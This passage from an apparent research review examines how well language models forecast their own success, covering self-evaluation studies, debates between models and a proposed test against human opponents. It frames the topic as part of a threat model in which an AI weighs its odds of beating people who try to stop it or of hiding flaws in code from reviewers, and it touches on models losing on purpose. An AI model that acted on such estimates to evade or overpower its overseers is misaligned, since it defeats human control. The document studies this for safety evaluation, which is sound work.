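A fairer test would give each model tasks that are equally hard for it. Barkan and colleagues did this in their contract experiment. Every model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each task, and every model was still overconfident.

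AUROC avoids this problem, since it doesn't improve just because a model succeeds more often. By this measure, there is little evidence that stronger models judge themselves better. Among the three model families Barkan and colleagues tested, only Claude's AUROC improved with ability on the short tasks. On the long repairs, the models that fixed more bugs were generally no better at predicting which of their repairs would work. Kaddour and colleagues saw no clear pattern among their three models, but three is too few to reveal one.

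Yang and colleagues tested eight models, including two pairs from the same companies. When asked before the task, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had slightly higher AUROCs than the lower-tier GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, but the lower-tier models had higher AUROCs when asked afterward. The lower-tier models also did better at the household tasks themselves, so a model's tier was a poor guide to its ability here. Across all eight models, those that completed more tasks also tended to judge their progress more accurately.

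The best evidence that stronger models predict success better comes from a related skill, recognising success after the fact. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B try each task 32 times, then asked each of the three models to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. Because every model judged the same attempts, differences in their own success rates could not affect the comparison. On the easier set, a random pick would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. Qwen3.5-9B was right 54% of the time, Tmax-9B 55% and GLM-5.2 65%. GLM-5.2 was also the best judge of Tmax-9B's attempts and of its own.

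This suggests that stronger models are better at checking finished work. They may not be better at forecasting, because a model can recognise a working program without having predicted that it could write one. The comparison included only one large model, so it isn't clear whether other large models have the same advantage.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three still newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks. The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the real times, but they were typically wrong by a factor of about three. Most were too high, whereas people usually expect to finish sooner than they do. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most pessimistic, forecasting about three times as long as it took, although it had overrated the quality of its finished programs. Because a model can underestimate itself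 in one respect and overestimate itself in another, its forecast of how long a task will take can't be used to predict whether it will succeed.

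## What contests show

In the studies described so far, nobody was trying to make the model fail. The best evidence from contests comes from debates in which both sides were models. Some other experiments studied how models compare themselves with other models or with people, but almost nothing is known about how well models predict their results in contests against people.

### Debates between models

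In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, which the researchers read as its estimated percentage chance of winning. The models placed their first bets before seeing any of the other side's arguments.

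The average bet was 72.9% after the opening speech and 83.3% after the closing speech. In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%), both sides finished with a bet above 75%.

The researchers then had each model debate a copy of itself under several sets of instructions. The table shows the average bet at each stage.

| Opponent and instructions | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
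| An identical copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| An identical copy, with each side's bets shown to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| An identical copy, with the odds given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| An identical copy, described as a highly skilled debater | 63.9% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| An identical copy, with a request to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 68.2% | 70.1% |

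In the second row, the models were told that their opponent was an equally competent copy, which makes the chance of winning 50%. Their average opening bet was 64%. When they were also told the 50% figure, the average was 50%. This suggests that the models could use the right figure when given it, but most did not work it out for themselves.

Even in that version, the average rose to 57.1% by the end. About half the rise came from two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen Max, that had started well below 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini bet exactly 50% after every opening and closing speech.

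Bets rose about as much when each side could see the other's bets as when they were private, even though a model that sees an equally able opponent bet 70% on itself has good reason to doubt its own 70%.

Describing the opponent as highly skilled didn't lower the average opening bet. Some models bet less (Gemma 3's average fell from 69% to 55%), but others bet more (Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 71% to 75%). The description seemed to slow the later rise in confidence.

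### Measuring overconfidence without a judge

Prasad and Nguyen had no reliable way to tell who won. They tried using six AI judges to decide the debates between different models, but all six agreed in only 38% of them. The judges also gave 72% of the wins to the side opposing the motion, although the researchers had tried to balance the motions.

Average overconfidence is still measurable because each debate has one winner and one loser. Half of the contestants win, so well-calibrated estimates must average 50%. The models were overconfident by an average of 22.9 percentage points after the opening speeches and 33.3 after the closing ones.

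Calibrated estimates from both sides should average 50% even if one side of the motion is easier to defend. If the opposing side wins 72% of the time, its estimates should average 72% and the other side's 28%, for an overall average of 50%.

As the paper says, it is logically impossible for both sides to have more than a 75% chance of winning. But two calibrated forecasters could occasionally both estimate more than 75% if they had seen different evidence, and here each model had just written a speech that its opponent had not yet read.

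After the closing speeches, both sides bet more than 75% on winning in 37 debates, and one side did so in another 19, for a total of 93 such bets. Exactly one side won each of the 37 debates, so even if all 19 of the other high bettors won, only 56 of the 93 bets could have been right. That is a success rate of at most about 60%, for bets that should have succeeded more than 75% of the time.

The rise in confidence during the debates is also a sign of poor calibration. If one side argues badly, its opponent can have good reason to become more confident, but the side arguing badly should then become less confident, and their average should stay at 50%.

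In debates between different models, comparing average bets with 50% measures the overconfidence of the whole group but not of each model, because some models may win more than half their debates. QwQ-32B's opening bets averaged 79%, which would be accurate if it won 79% of its debates. When a model debates a copy of itself, it necessarily wins half the debates, so its bets can be compared with 50%. QwQ's average bet against its copy rose from 71% to 88%, so by the end it was overconfident by 38 points. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash was not overconfident against its copy, with bets averaging 43% at the start and 49% at the end. Prasad and Nguyen found no relationship between overconfidence and a model's size, its benchmark scores or whether it was a reasoning model.

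Nobody can calculate an AUROC for these bets without reliable results. The debates therefore show a lot about calibration but nothing about discrimination, which a model would need to choose its contests well.

### Whether the bets were sincere

The models were also playing for tokens, so their bets did not reflect only how likely they thought they were to win. Each model started with 100 tokens, and the winner kept its own bet and took the loser's.

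However they are read, these rules do not reward an honest estimate, so a model with a 70% chance of winning should not bet 70. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of winning, bets *b*, and faces an opponent who bets *a*. If "receiving its own bet" means getting the stake back, the average gain is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*, which is highest when the model bets nothing. If it means winning an extra amount equal to the stake, the average gain is *pa* + (2*p* − 1)*b*, and the model should bet everything when *p* is above 50% and nothing when it is below.

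At least one model bet strategically. Its reasoning was that its copy would bet a lot, so it should bet the maximum to collect the largest payout. This was probably uncommon. Prasad and Nguyen used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare each bet with the accompanying private reasoning. In the debates between different models, it classified 94% of the bets as matching the reasoning and 3% as too high, compared with 86% and 12% in the private debates between copies. The check is rough because the reasoning often contained no number to compare with the bet. The debates with stated odds are further evidence that most models treated the bet as a probability, since their opening bets stayed close to 50%.

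A harder problem is that a debater may still be arguing its side when it bets. The instructions asked for sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win" in the rebuttal, and for a clear reason to vote for the speaker's side in the closing speech. The models bet straight after writing each speech. A model could bet high as part of arguing its side, or because it had persuaded itself by listing only the reasons it would win.

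The last row of the table supports the idea that one-sided reasoning contributed to the rise. When the researchers asked models to consider why the opponent could win, confidence rose by 3 points instead of 11. The opening bets were no lower, though, so one-sided reasoning may not explain why confidence started high. The experiment also can't show whether the models had been sincere, because the new instructions could have changed their actual estimates or just made them argue less.

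An extra experiment with four speeches per side gives another reason to be less certain of the starting level than of the rise. The average opening bet was only 49.7%, and it rose to 58.6% by the end. Only five of the ten models could follow the longer format, but those five had averaged about 73% at the start of the main debates and 59% against their copies. The choice of models therefore can't explain the low start, as Prasad and Nguyen suggest it does. Something else about the experiment must have lowered the opening bets.

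### Newer debate studies

All these debates took place between February and May 2025, and the models that took part are now far behind the best. No one seems to have published a direct replication with newer models. Since Claude Opus 5 usually underrated the programs it rebuilt, we can't assume current models would be as overconfident in a debate.

In several later studies, models discussed a question to reach the right answer. These studies test how models respond to disagreement, though they are not contests, because all the models can be right at once. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. A model that changed its answer usually became more confident, and one that defended its original answer did not become less confident.

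Confidence can reasonably rise when two models agree after examining each other's arguments. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), confidence became only slightly better at predicting who was right, with the AUROC rising from 0.54 in the first round to 0.61 in the second. A model's second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with whether its answer was correct.

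*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that models' confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy after debate than after each model reviewed its own answer alone. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, a Ministral model averaged 98% confidence and 14% accuracy. Depending on the model, 79% to 96% of the confidence scores in the study were exactly 100, so a good argument could rarely raise a score, and the scores could do little to distinguish more certain answers from less certain ones.

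These results make it less likely that the 2025 findings were due only to the betting rules or to having a side to defend. But they concern confidence in an answer rather than the chance of beating an opponent.

### How models rate themselves against others

A model that overestimates itself could still forecast a contest correctly, if it overestimates its opponent by the same amount.

People often overestimate their own score while underestimating how they compare with others, or the reverse. The overconfidence researchers Don Moore and Paul Healy argued in 2008 that this happens because people have poor information about their own performance and even worse information about other people's. Both estimates therefore stay too close to a middling score, especially the estimate for others. Suppose everyone scores 20% on a hard test. Someone might guess 40% for themselves and 50% for everyone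 else, which overestimates their own score by 20 points but wrongly places them below average. On an easy test, the same tendency makes people underestimate their scores but believe that they beat the others.

If models behaved like this, their overconfidence on hard tasks would not necessarily carry over to contests. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tried to test whether they do, using GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each model read sets of ten science questions and estimated how many it would get right, first as itself and then in the role of an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The researchers then subtracted each model's overconfidence as itself from its overconfidence in each role.

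For example, suppose a model gets six questions out of ten right in every role, but predicts seven as itself, nine as an expert and four as a layperson. Its overconfidence is 10 percentage points as itself, 30 as an expert and −20 as a layperson. Subtracting the 10 points from the other two figures gives scores of +20 for the expert and −30 for the layperson. All three models had positive scores for experts and negative scores for laypeople.

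The paper uses "overplacement" for a positive score, which means that the model rated the other person too highly compared with itself. This is the opposite of the word's usual meaning. The models rated themselves too low compared with experts and too high compared with laypeople.

Even that conclusion depends on treating the roles as real people. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed between roles, so a low estimate for the "layperson" role counted as an underestimate. Real laypeople would probably get fewer of these questions right, so a low estimate for them could be accurate.

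Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models judge their own answers against those of other models, though only after the fact. Five models answered questions about long passages and explained their reasoning. Each model then picked the better answer from pairs in which one was right and the other wrong. In pairs that included its own answer, DeepSeek-V3's choices implied that it beat the other models 73% of the time, but it had actually won 66%.

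The stronger models overestimated themselves in this way, while the weaker ones often preferred a rival's wrong answer to their own correct one. DeepSeek's error of 7 points was much smaller than the overconfidence in the debates, but DeepSeek could reread the passage and compare two finished answers, and it did not have to predict how a rival would respond.

Part of this bias came from models recognising their own writing. A model was less likely to favour its own wrong answer after two words in that answer were replaced with synonyms. But when the model rewrote the rival's answer in its own style, it favoured its own wrong answers more. With no difference in style, it seems to have picked the answer it agreed with. A model judging whether it is winning an argument could make the same mistake, because the faulty reasoning that led it to a bad argument would also make that argument look good.

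### What models expect of human players

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested whether models play differently when told that their opponents are people. In the game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0, which is the best guess only if everyone else reasons that far too.

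Kim gave 28 models three versions of the game, 50 times each, with humans, other AI models or "AI models like you" as the opponents. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against people. Their median guess was 20 against people and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim concludes that these models rate themselves as the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then people.

The evidence that the models rank themselves above other AIs is weak. For 13 of the 21 models, the median guess was the same whether or not the AIs were described as "like you". Their guesses differed much more between human and AI opponents, but this was not necessarily a mistake. Kim notes that people in earlier experiments typically guessed between 22 and 33. Two-thirds of that is between 15 and 22, so 20 is a good guess against people.

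The models may have been less accurate about other AIs. If all 28 had played one another using their median guesses against AIs, the average guess would have been about 7.8 and the winning target about 5.2. The models that guessed 0 would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which guessed 5, because they overestimated how consistently other models would reason.

This is evidence that a model can adjust its strategy to suit human opponents. But no people took part, there were no winners, and Kim never asked the models to estimate their chances of winning. A model might choose a good number and still badly misjudge its chances.

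### People and models on the same questions

The closest human comparison for the debates is a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep, which Prasad and Nguyen cite. American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, close to the models' 64% against their own copies. But the debaters' estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 15 for the models against copies and 8 against other models. Even numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would vary less than the debaters' estimates, with a standard deviation of 29.

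Prasad and Nguyen suggest that people adjust their estimates more to the situation. If so, people might be better at telling which debates they will win. But a wide spread could also mean that some people are always confident and others never are, and the average and standard deviation are consistent with either explanation. The models also had less reason to vary their opening bets, since they had not yet seen the other side's case.

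In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same questions. In their first study, 502 people and two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, predicted the winners of American football games during the 2023–24 season. After making each week's predictions, but before the games, they estimated how many would be correct. The last column shows how far off these estimates were on average, in either direction, for one person or for one week of a model's predictions.

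| | Correct predictions | Estimated correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

On average, people were slightly underconfident, ChatGPT was almost exactly right, and Bard was probably overconfident. ChatGPT's estimates barely changed from week to week, with a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 12.5 for its results. This was sensible because there may have been no real differences between weeks to predict. With about 14 games a week, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 points.

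Here, the models forecast contests between people and did not take part themselves. ChatGPT-3.5's estimate was much closer to the truth than the average estimate in the debates. This fits the idea that taking part makes a model's estimates worse, but the models and tasks differed too much to be sure.

Good calibration on football doesn't mean that models are well calibrated in general. On reasoning problems with known answers, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that all five models they tested overestimated their chance of being right, by 20% to 60%. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of research by Cash and colleagues, reports that both people and models tended to be overconfident before a task, but only people adjusted their estimates afterwards.

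A study by Moore, a co-author of the LifeEval paper by Michael and colleagues, may offer a more direct comparison. People and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as in the game show *Family Feud*, then estimated their own scores and other players' scores. *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, on the Social Science Prediction Platform, invited researchers to submit predictions of the results until 30 November 2026, and the results do not seem to have been published yet. The study measures overplacement, but the players do not try to stop one another from succeeding.

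### Forecasts against real people

A literature search found no experiment in which a model forecast its result against human opponents and then played them. The search did not look separately at chess, negotiation, persuasion or hacking competitions, so some may exist. A related paper, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), instead studied what people expected of the models. Its participants played Kim's guessing game for a £3 prize in groups with ChatGPT and Claude.

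The overconfidence measured in debates between models doesn't show how overconfident they would be against people. Two copies of a model each win half the time, but the model might win 80% of its debates against people, or only 20%. If it put its chances at 75% on average, that estimate would be slightly too low in the first case and far too high in the second.

Asking the human opponents for their own estimates would only partly solve this. In a contest with one winner, the two sides' average estimates should add up to 100%. If the model averages 80% and its opponents average 50%, the sum is 30 points too high. Only the results of the contests would show how much of that error is the model's.

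The debates suggest that a model might not adjust its estimate of success to a human opponent's skill. On average, the models' opening bets were about the same whether the instructions described the opponent as equally able or highly skilled. Suppose a model trying to hide flaws in code always puts its chance of success at 70%. Its estimate would be 60 points too high against the careful reviewers in the earlier example, who miss one flaw in ten, and 20 points too low against the hasty ones, who miss nine in ten. A model could plausibly do better than this, since most models in Kim's study changed their play when told who they were facing. Nobody seems to have tested whether they also change their estimates of winning when the opponent is a real person.

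## Designing a test with human opponents

To find out how well a model predicts its results against people, researchers would have to collect its forecasts and then have it play against human opponents. Researchers have used the methods in the procedure proposed here separately, but nobody seems to have combined them all.

1. Choose a harmless contest in which people already have skill ratings, and recruit rated players who agree to take part.
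2. Fix the rules, the time limits, the tools, what each side knows about the other and what counts as a win.
3. Assign opponents of different strengths at random, so that the model can't pick its matches.
4. Before each match, ask the model how well it would do alone, how well the human would do, and who will win.
5. Ask who will win again at fixed points during play.
6. Compare the forecasts with the results, separately for each level of opponent.

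### Choosing the contest

Chess is the easiest place to start, because it harms nobody, the result is rarely in dispute and tens of millions of people have ratings. Models have also become good enough to compete with human players. *LLM CHESS* (2025) had models play a chess engine of known strength and found that only one, OpenAI's o3, was better than the average player on the website Chess.com. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Plenty of people play below, near and above the two models' level.

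Such ratings can be too imprecise to establish a model's true chances, though. If a rating came from only 30 close-to-even games with few draws, the 95% margin of error would be about 130 points either way. Against an opponent with the same rating, the model's true expected score could then be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

A rating from a public site may also be a poor measure of how well a model plays against people. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a Lichess rating for a chess model, but only 13% of the fast games used to calculate it had a human opponent. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which surveys 13 papers on chess language models, found that only five estimated a rating at all, and their methods differed too much for the ratings to be compared. The team should therefore use ratings to choose opponents and judge the forecasts by the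 match results.

Negotiation is closer to the kind of resistance that matters for safety. In *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), models and people play more than 57 text games, some of which involve bargaining or bluffing. *TextArena* rates them with TrueSkill, which estimates a player's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate, and also works for teams. But *TextArena* treats all human players as a single competitor called "Humanity". A test that varies the strength of human opponents would have to rate each person individually.

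In a debate, human judges who don't know which debater is the model could pick the winner. Each pair should debate every motion twice and swap sides, in case one side is easier to defend.

Security competitions already rank human teams, but in the common format the teams race to solve the same puzzles without interfering with one another. A better format would have each team attack the others' machines while protecting its own, on an isolated network. Human opponents stronger than the model may be hard to find. According to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the best agent's score on one competition's challenges would have placed it second among the top ten human teams. Organisers could handicap the model, for example by giving it less time.

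### Fixing the conditions

A small change in conditions can greatly change a model's results. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered an agent based on Claude Code in two security competitions a week apart. In the first, it solved 19 of 20 challenges and came 21st out of about 400 teams. In the second, it solved 5 of 62 and came 2,496th out of about 8,100. About two-thirds of the second competition's challenges required working with external machines, which the software around the model was not designed to do.

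A forecast based on the first event would have been far too high for the second. This error would show poor self-knowledge only if the model had known about the change, so the question must list the tools the model will have.

A chess test needs rules for colours and draws. According to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024), White usually scores about 54% to 56%, so each pair should play an even number of games and swap colours. Draws make the question "how likely are you to win?" ambiguous, because chess ratings predict a score that counts a draw as half a win. In Milvang's data, about 40% of games were draws when the players' ratings averaged 2400, so two equal players at that level would each expect to score 50% but win only about 30% of their games.

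The model should therefore give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Each match happens only once, so the team needs a scoring rule that rewards honesty on single forecasts, such as the Brier score. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, used a version for more than two outcomes. They paid people 1 + 2*p* − *w* dollars, where *p* was the probability the person had given to the actual outcome and *w* was the sum of the squares of all the person's probabilities. A model that gives 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss has a *w* of 0.38, so it scores 1.62 if it wins, 1.22 if it draws and 1.02 if it loses.

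Paying for accurate forecasts can tempt players to lose on purpose, since anyone can predict a score of zero and then score zero. Moore and Healy discouraged this by paying up to $25 for a good result and at most $2 for a forecast. Of 492 easy quizzes, only 11 ended with a score of 0 or 1, and only three of those followed a forecast below 2. The human players in the proposed test should likewise earn most of their money by winning, so that they try hard to beat the model. Imaginary payments may not stop a model from losing deliberately, which is one more reason to compare its play with its results in ordinary games.

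The team must also decide what the two sides know about each other. People may play differently if they know they are facing a model, so either all of them should know or none should. The team could tell the model its opponent's rating in some matches, show it a few of the person's past games in others, and give it neither in the rest. If its forecasts changed with the rating but not with the games, the model could use a stated rating but could not judge a person's skill from their play.

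The model should estimate its chances of success before any play and in a separate prompt, because *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that models were less overconfident on hard questions when they gave estimates without also answering the questions.

Asking during the match is harder, because the question might change how the model plays. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) describes how researchers studying the party game Mafia avoid this by questioning the model in a copy of the conversation, so its answers never enter the game. The copy should contain the whole game so far. When Joshi asked models about isolated positions, the results overstated their performance in real games by 28 points in one case and 41 in another.

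In chess, the team can compare the model's forecasts during play with a strong engine's evaluation of the position. If the engine rates the position as even but the model forecasts an 80% chance of winning because it overlooked a threat, it has misjudged the board. If the model correctly rates the position as even and still forecasts 80% against a much stronger player, it has more likely misjudged the opponent.

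### Three questions instead of one

A model can predict its own score accurately but misjudge its opponent's. Suppose a model and a person attempt the same 20 chess puzzles, and whoever solves more wins. The model predicts that it will solve 14 and the person 11, and gives itself an 80% chance of winning. It solves 14, as predicted, but loses because the person solves 16.

Moore and Healy measure overplacement as the lead a person expected minus the lead they actually had. Here the model expected to lead by 3 puzzles (14 − 11) but trailed by 2 (14 − 16), so its overplacement is 5 puzzles. All of it comes from underrating the human. The model predicted its own score exactly, so testing it alone would have shown no error.

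A model might make this kind of mistake by assuming that whatever is hard for it is hard for everyone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* reports that challenges that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for agents, and the reverse. Chess puzzles show a similar difference. Lichess rates each puzzle by how often people fail it, and under the standard formula, an extra 200 points should multiply a person's odds of solving it by about 0.32. For the language models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the odds fell less, by a factor of 0.72 for short puzzles and 0.45 for longer ones. A model that judged people by its own results would therefore underestimate how much more often they fail the harder puzzles.

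The third answer is needed as well as the first two because people can know how good both sides are and still misjudge who will win. In *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions* (2003), Windschitl, Kruger and Simms paired up students for a trivia contest and asked each for their chance of winning in 30 categories. As in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the chances should have averaged 50%. Among those who answered in percentages, the average was 63% for easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and 19% for hard ones, such as baroque music. The students focused mostly on their own knowledge and paid too little attention to the fact that their rival would find the same categories easy or hard.

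In a follow-up experiment, Windschitl and colleagues asked students to rate their own knowledge and their rival's, and to estimate their own chance of winning. They asked some students for the rival's chance instead, because a question about winning draws attention to the person it asks about. The same variation would work for a model. In half of the matches, the team could ask how likely the human is to win. If the model gives itself a 70% chance but gives the human 50% in similar matches, its answers depend on the wording.

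Nobody plays ordinary chess alone, so the first two questions need a substitute task. Both sides could make their predictions and then solve the same set of puzzles or play the same fixed engine. For negotiation, each side could bargain with the same scripted program.

### A worked example with chess ratings

Chess players' ratings come from a formula devised by Arpad Elo. If a model has rating *R*_model and its opponent *R*_opponent, the model's expected score is

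E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_model)/400)).

For a model rated 1800 and an opponent rated 1600, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.32, so the expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76.

Suppose this model forecasts scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 against opponents rated 1600, 1800 and 2000. The last column gives the rating the model would need for each forecast to be right.

| Opponent's rating | Expected score | Model's forecast | Overconfidence | Rating the forecast implies |
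|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1841 |
| 1800 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1947 |
| 2000 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 2070 |

The model is overconfident by 0.20 on average. It also adjusts too little for the opponent's strength. Its forecast drops by 0.20 between the weakest opponent and the strongest, while the expected score drops by 0.52.

If the model's only mistake were to overrate itself, the last column would have the same number in every row. A model that believed its rating was 1947 would forecast 0.88, 0.70 and 0.42. This model's implied rating rises with the opponent's, so it must be misjudging something else. It might know that it is rated 1800 but treat its opponents as if they were rated 1559, 1653 and 1730. The forecasts alone can't distinguish this from a mixture of errors about both sides, so the team should also ask the model about itself and its opponents separately.

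Rated chess players make a milder version of the first mistake. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 of them, who on average put their true ability 89 points above their rating. By Elo's formula, that means expecting to score about 63% against an opponent with the same rating. A year later, only 11% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. The human opponents should therefore give forecasts too. Because the strongest players were well calibrated, the team should compare the model with players of similar strength.

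The formula is only an approximation. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024), a report for the international chess federation, found that players with a 200-point advantage had been scoring 68% in recent years, not the 76% the formula predicts. The federation adjusted its ratings in March 2024 to correct this. If the same were true in the example, the real expected scores would be 0.68, 0.50 and 0.32. The model's average overconfidence would still be 0.20, but its forecasts should have dropped by only 0.36 between the weakest and strongest opponents, not 0.52. Someone who trusted the formula would mistake some of the error in the ratings for error in the model's forecasts.

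### How many games the test needs

Matches against people are slow and expensive, so the team should work out in advance how many it needs. Suppose it wants to tell a true win rate of 60% from one of 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (5% significance), and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that is (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of games is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]²/(p₁ − p₀)²,

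where *p*₀ is 0.5 and *p*₁ is 0.6. The top of the fraction is (0.98 + 0.41)², or about 1.94, and the bottom is 0.01, so the team needs about 190 games. Telling 55% from 50% would take about 780.

Large errors take far fewer games to detect. Ignoring draws, the team could detect the example model's error against 2000-rated players in about 15 games, and its error against equally rated players in about 45. Detecting its error of 0.04 against 1600-rated players would take about 800 games. If the team tested the model only against weaker opponents, it could easily conclude that the model was well calibrated.

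Draws reduce the number of games needed, because they make the scores vary less. If 40% of games are draws, about 115 games are enough to tell an average score of 60% from one of 50%.

Playing the same people repeatedly increases the number of games needed, because the results depend partly on the person. Suppose 20 people play about ten games each, and the results of any two games with the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The team then needs about 280 games instead of 190. Recruiting many people for a few games each is better, though it gives them less time to learn how the model plays.

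High forecasts are the hardest to check. A model that will act only when it has a 90% chance of success is dangerous if its 90% forecasts are reliable. If it wins 18 of 20 matches in which it gave that forecast, its true win rate could still be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Random assignment may also produce few such forecasts. The team could therefore add a second stage in which the model may decline matches and a loss deducts nine times as many points as a win adds. This would show how well the model does when it chooses its matches, but the team should report those results separately because of that selection.

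### What small contests cannot reach

Even a perfect result in this test would apply only to one person playing by agreed rules. People determined to stop an AI system could coordinate, call for help, or change the rules, for example by cutting off its electricity or passing a law. A chess opponent can't do any of this, so we can learn little from the model's chess forecasts about whether it would take such responses into account.

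People also learn between games. Suppose a model wins 70% of its first games against opponents but only 40% of its tenth games, because by then they know its habits. If it always forecasts 70%, it will appear calibrated in a test that uses a new opponent for every game, but its forecast will be 30 points too high by the tenth game against the same person.

A large conflict may also require many steps to succeed, so small errors in the estimate for each step compound. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the model gives each a 95% chance of success. If the steps are independent, those estimates imply that the whole plan will work about 60% of the time. If the true figure is 92% per step, the plan will work only about 43% of the time. The team would need nearly 500 contests to detect that 3-point error in a single step, but the resulting forecast for the whole plan is 16 points too high. The steps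 probably wouldn't be independent, because someone who noticed the third step could make all the later ones harder.

A single conflict that can't be repeated gives almost no information about calibration. If a model forecasts a 90% chance of victory and loses, the forecast may still have been accurate. Forecasting tournaments can average over hundreds of one-off events because no single event decides whether the tournament continues. To apply the results of small contests, such as chess games, to a large conflict, we would have to assume that the model makes the same kinds of error in both, and we can't test that assumption by running more small contests.

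### Evidence from harder contests

The team could at least check whether the model's forecasts become less accurate as the contests become more like a real conflict. For each change to the contests, the team should tell the model beforehand and collect a new round of forecasts.

The test could let the human players work together. Three players could consult one another, or a single player could be allowed to call in a stronger one once per game. In the second case, the model should lower its forecast of winning before the player calls for help. If it lowers the forecast only afterwards, it failed to account for help it had been told was available.

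A test can also use games that neither side has played before. Models are trained on a lot of text about chess, including how often players of different ratings beat one another, so good forecasts of chess results might be mostly recall. Joshi avoided this by inventing a chess variant in which each side secretly chooses one of its pieces to be the king and can later transfer that status to another piece. Before each move, the model stated where it thought the opponent's hidden king was. In 62 captures, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had put the probability that the piece was the hidden king above 50%, but it was right only once.

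This failure to read an opponent comes mainly from one small model that did unusually badly in another calibration study. The pieces a player can capture are also less likely than others to be the hidden king. The opponent was a simple fixed-rule program, which made the results easy to compare, but a person would probably notice where the model was searching and hide the king somewhere else. Joshi also points out that a model can be wrong about the hidden piece and still win, so recording only the winners would miss these errors.

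The most informative addition to the test would be opponents who adapt. The team could give half of the participants records of the model's earlier games and time to study them, and give the other half nothing. The difference in results would show how much people gain from preparation, and the model's forecasts for the two groups would show whether it had accounted for that gain. The same people could then play a series of games, with the model forecasting its chances before each one.

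To test how far the results carry over, the team could fit a correction to the model's forecasts against single chess players, then apply it unchanged to teams, then to unfamiliar games, and then to people who had studied the model. If the corrected forecasts stayed accurate each time, that would be some reason to trust them in a kind of contest nobody had tried. If they became less accurate with each step towards more realistic opposition, the model's estimate of its chances in a large conflict would probably be even less accurate, though the trend could not show whether that estimate would be too high or too low.

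## What the estimates rest on, and how training and experience change them

A model asked whether it can fix a bug might base its answer on something specific to itself, such as how familiar the code is, or on what it has read about AI models in general. In the second case, another model could answer the question just as well. The basis for the answer affects how far we can trust an old measurement of the model's self-estimates after it gains experience or its developers retrain it. The experiments on this all used tasks with no opponent.

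### Self-knowledge or a general picture of AI

If a model knows something about itself that its training data doesn't contain, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model to answer, without any written reasoning, questions like "what would the second character of your reply to this prompt be?" or "would you pick the more wealth-seeking option here?" They asked about a property of the reply because a model could produce the reply itself just by responding to the prompt.

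Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

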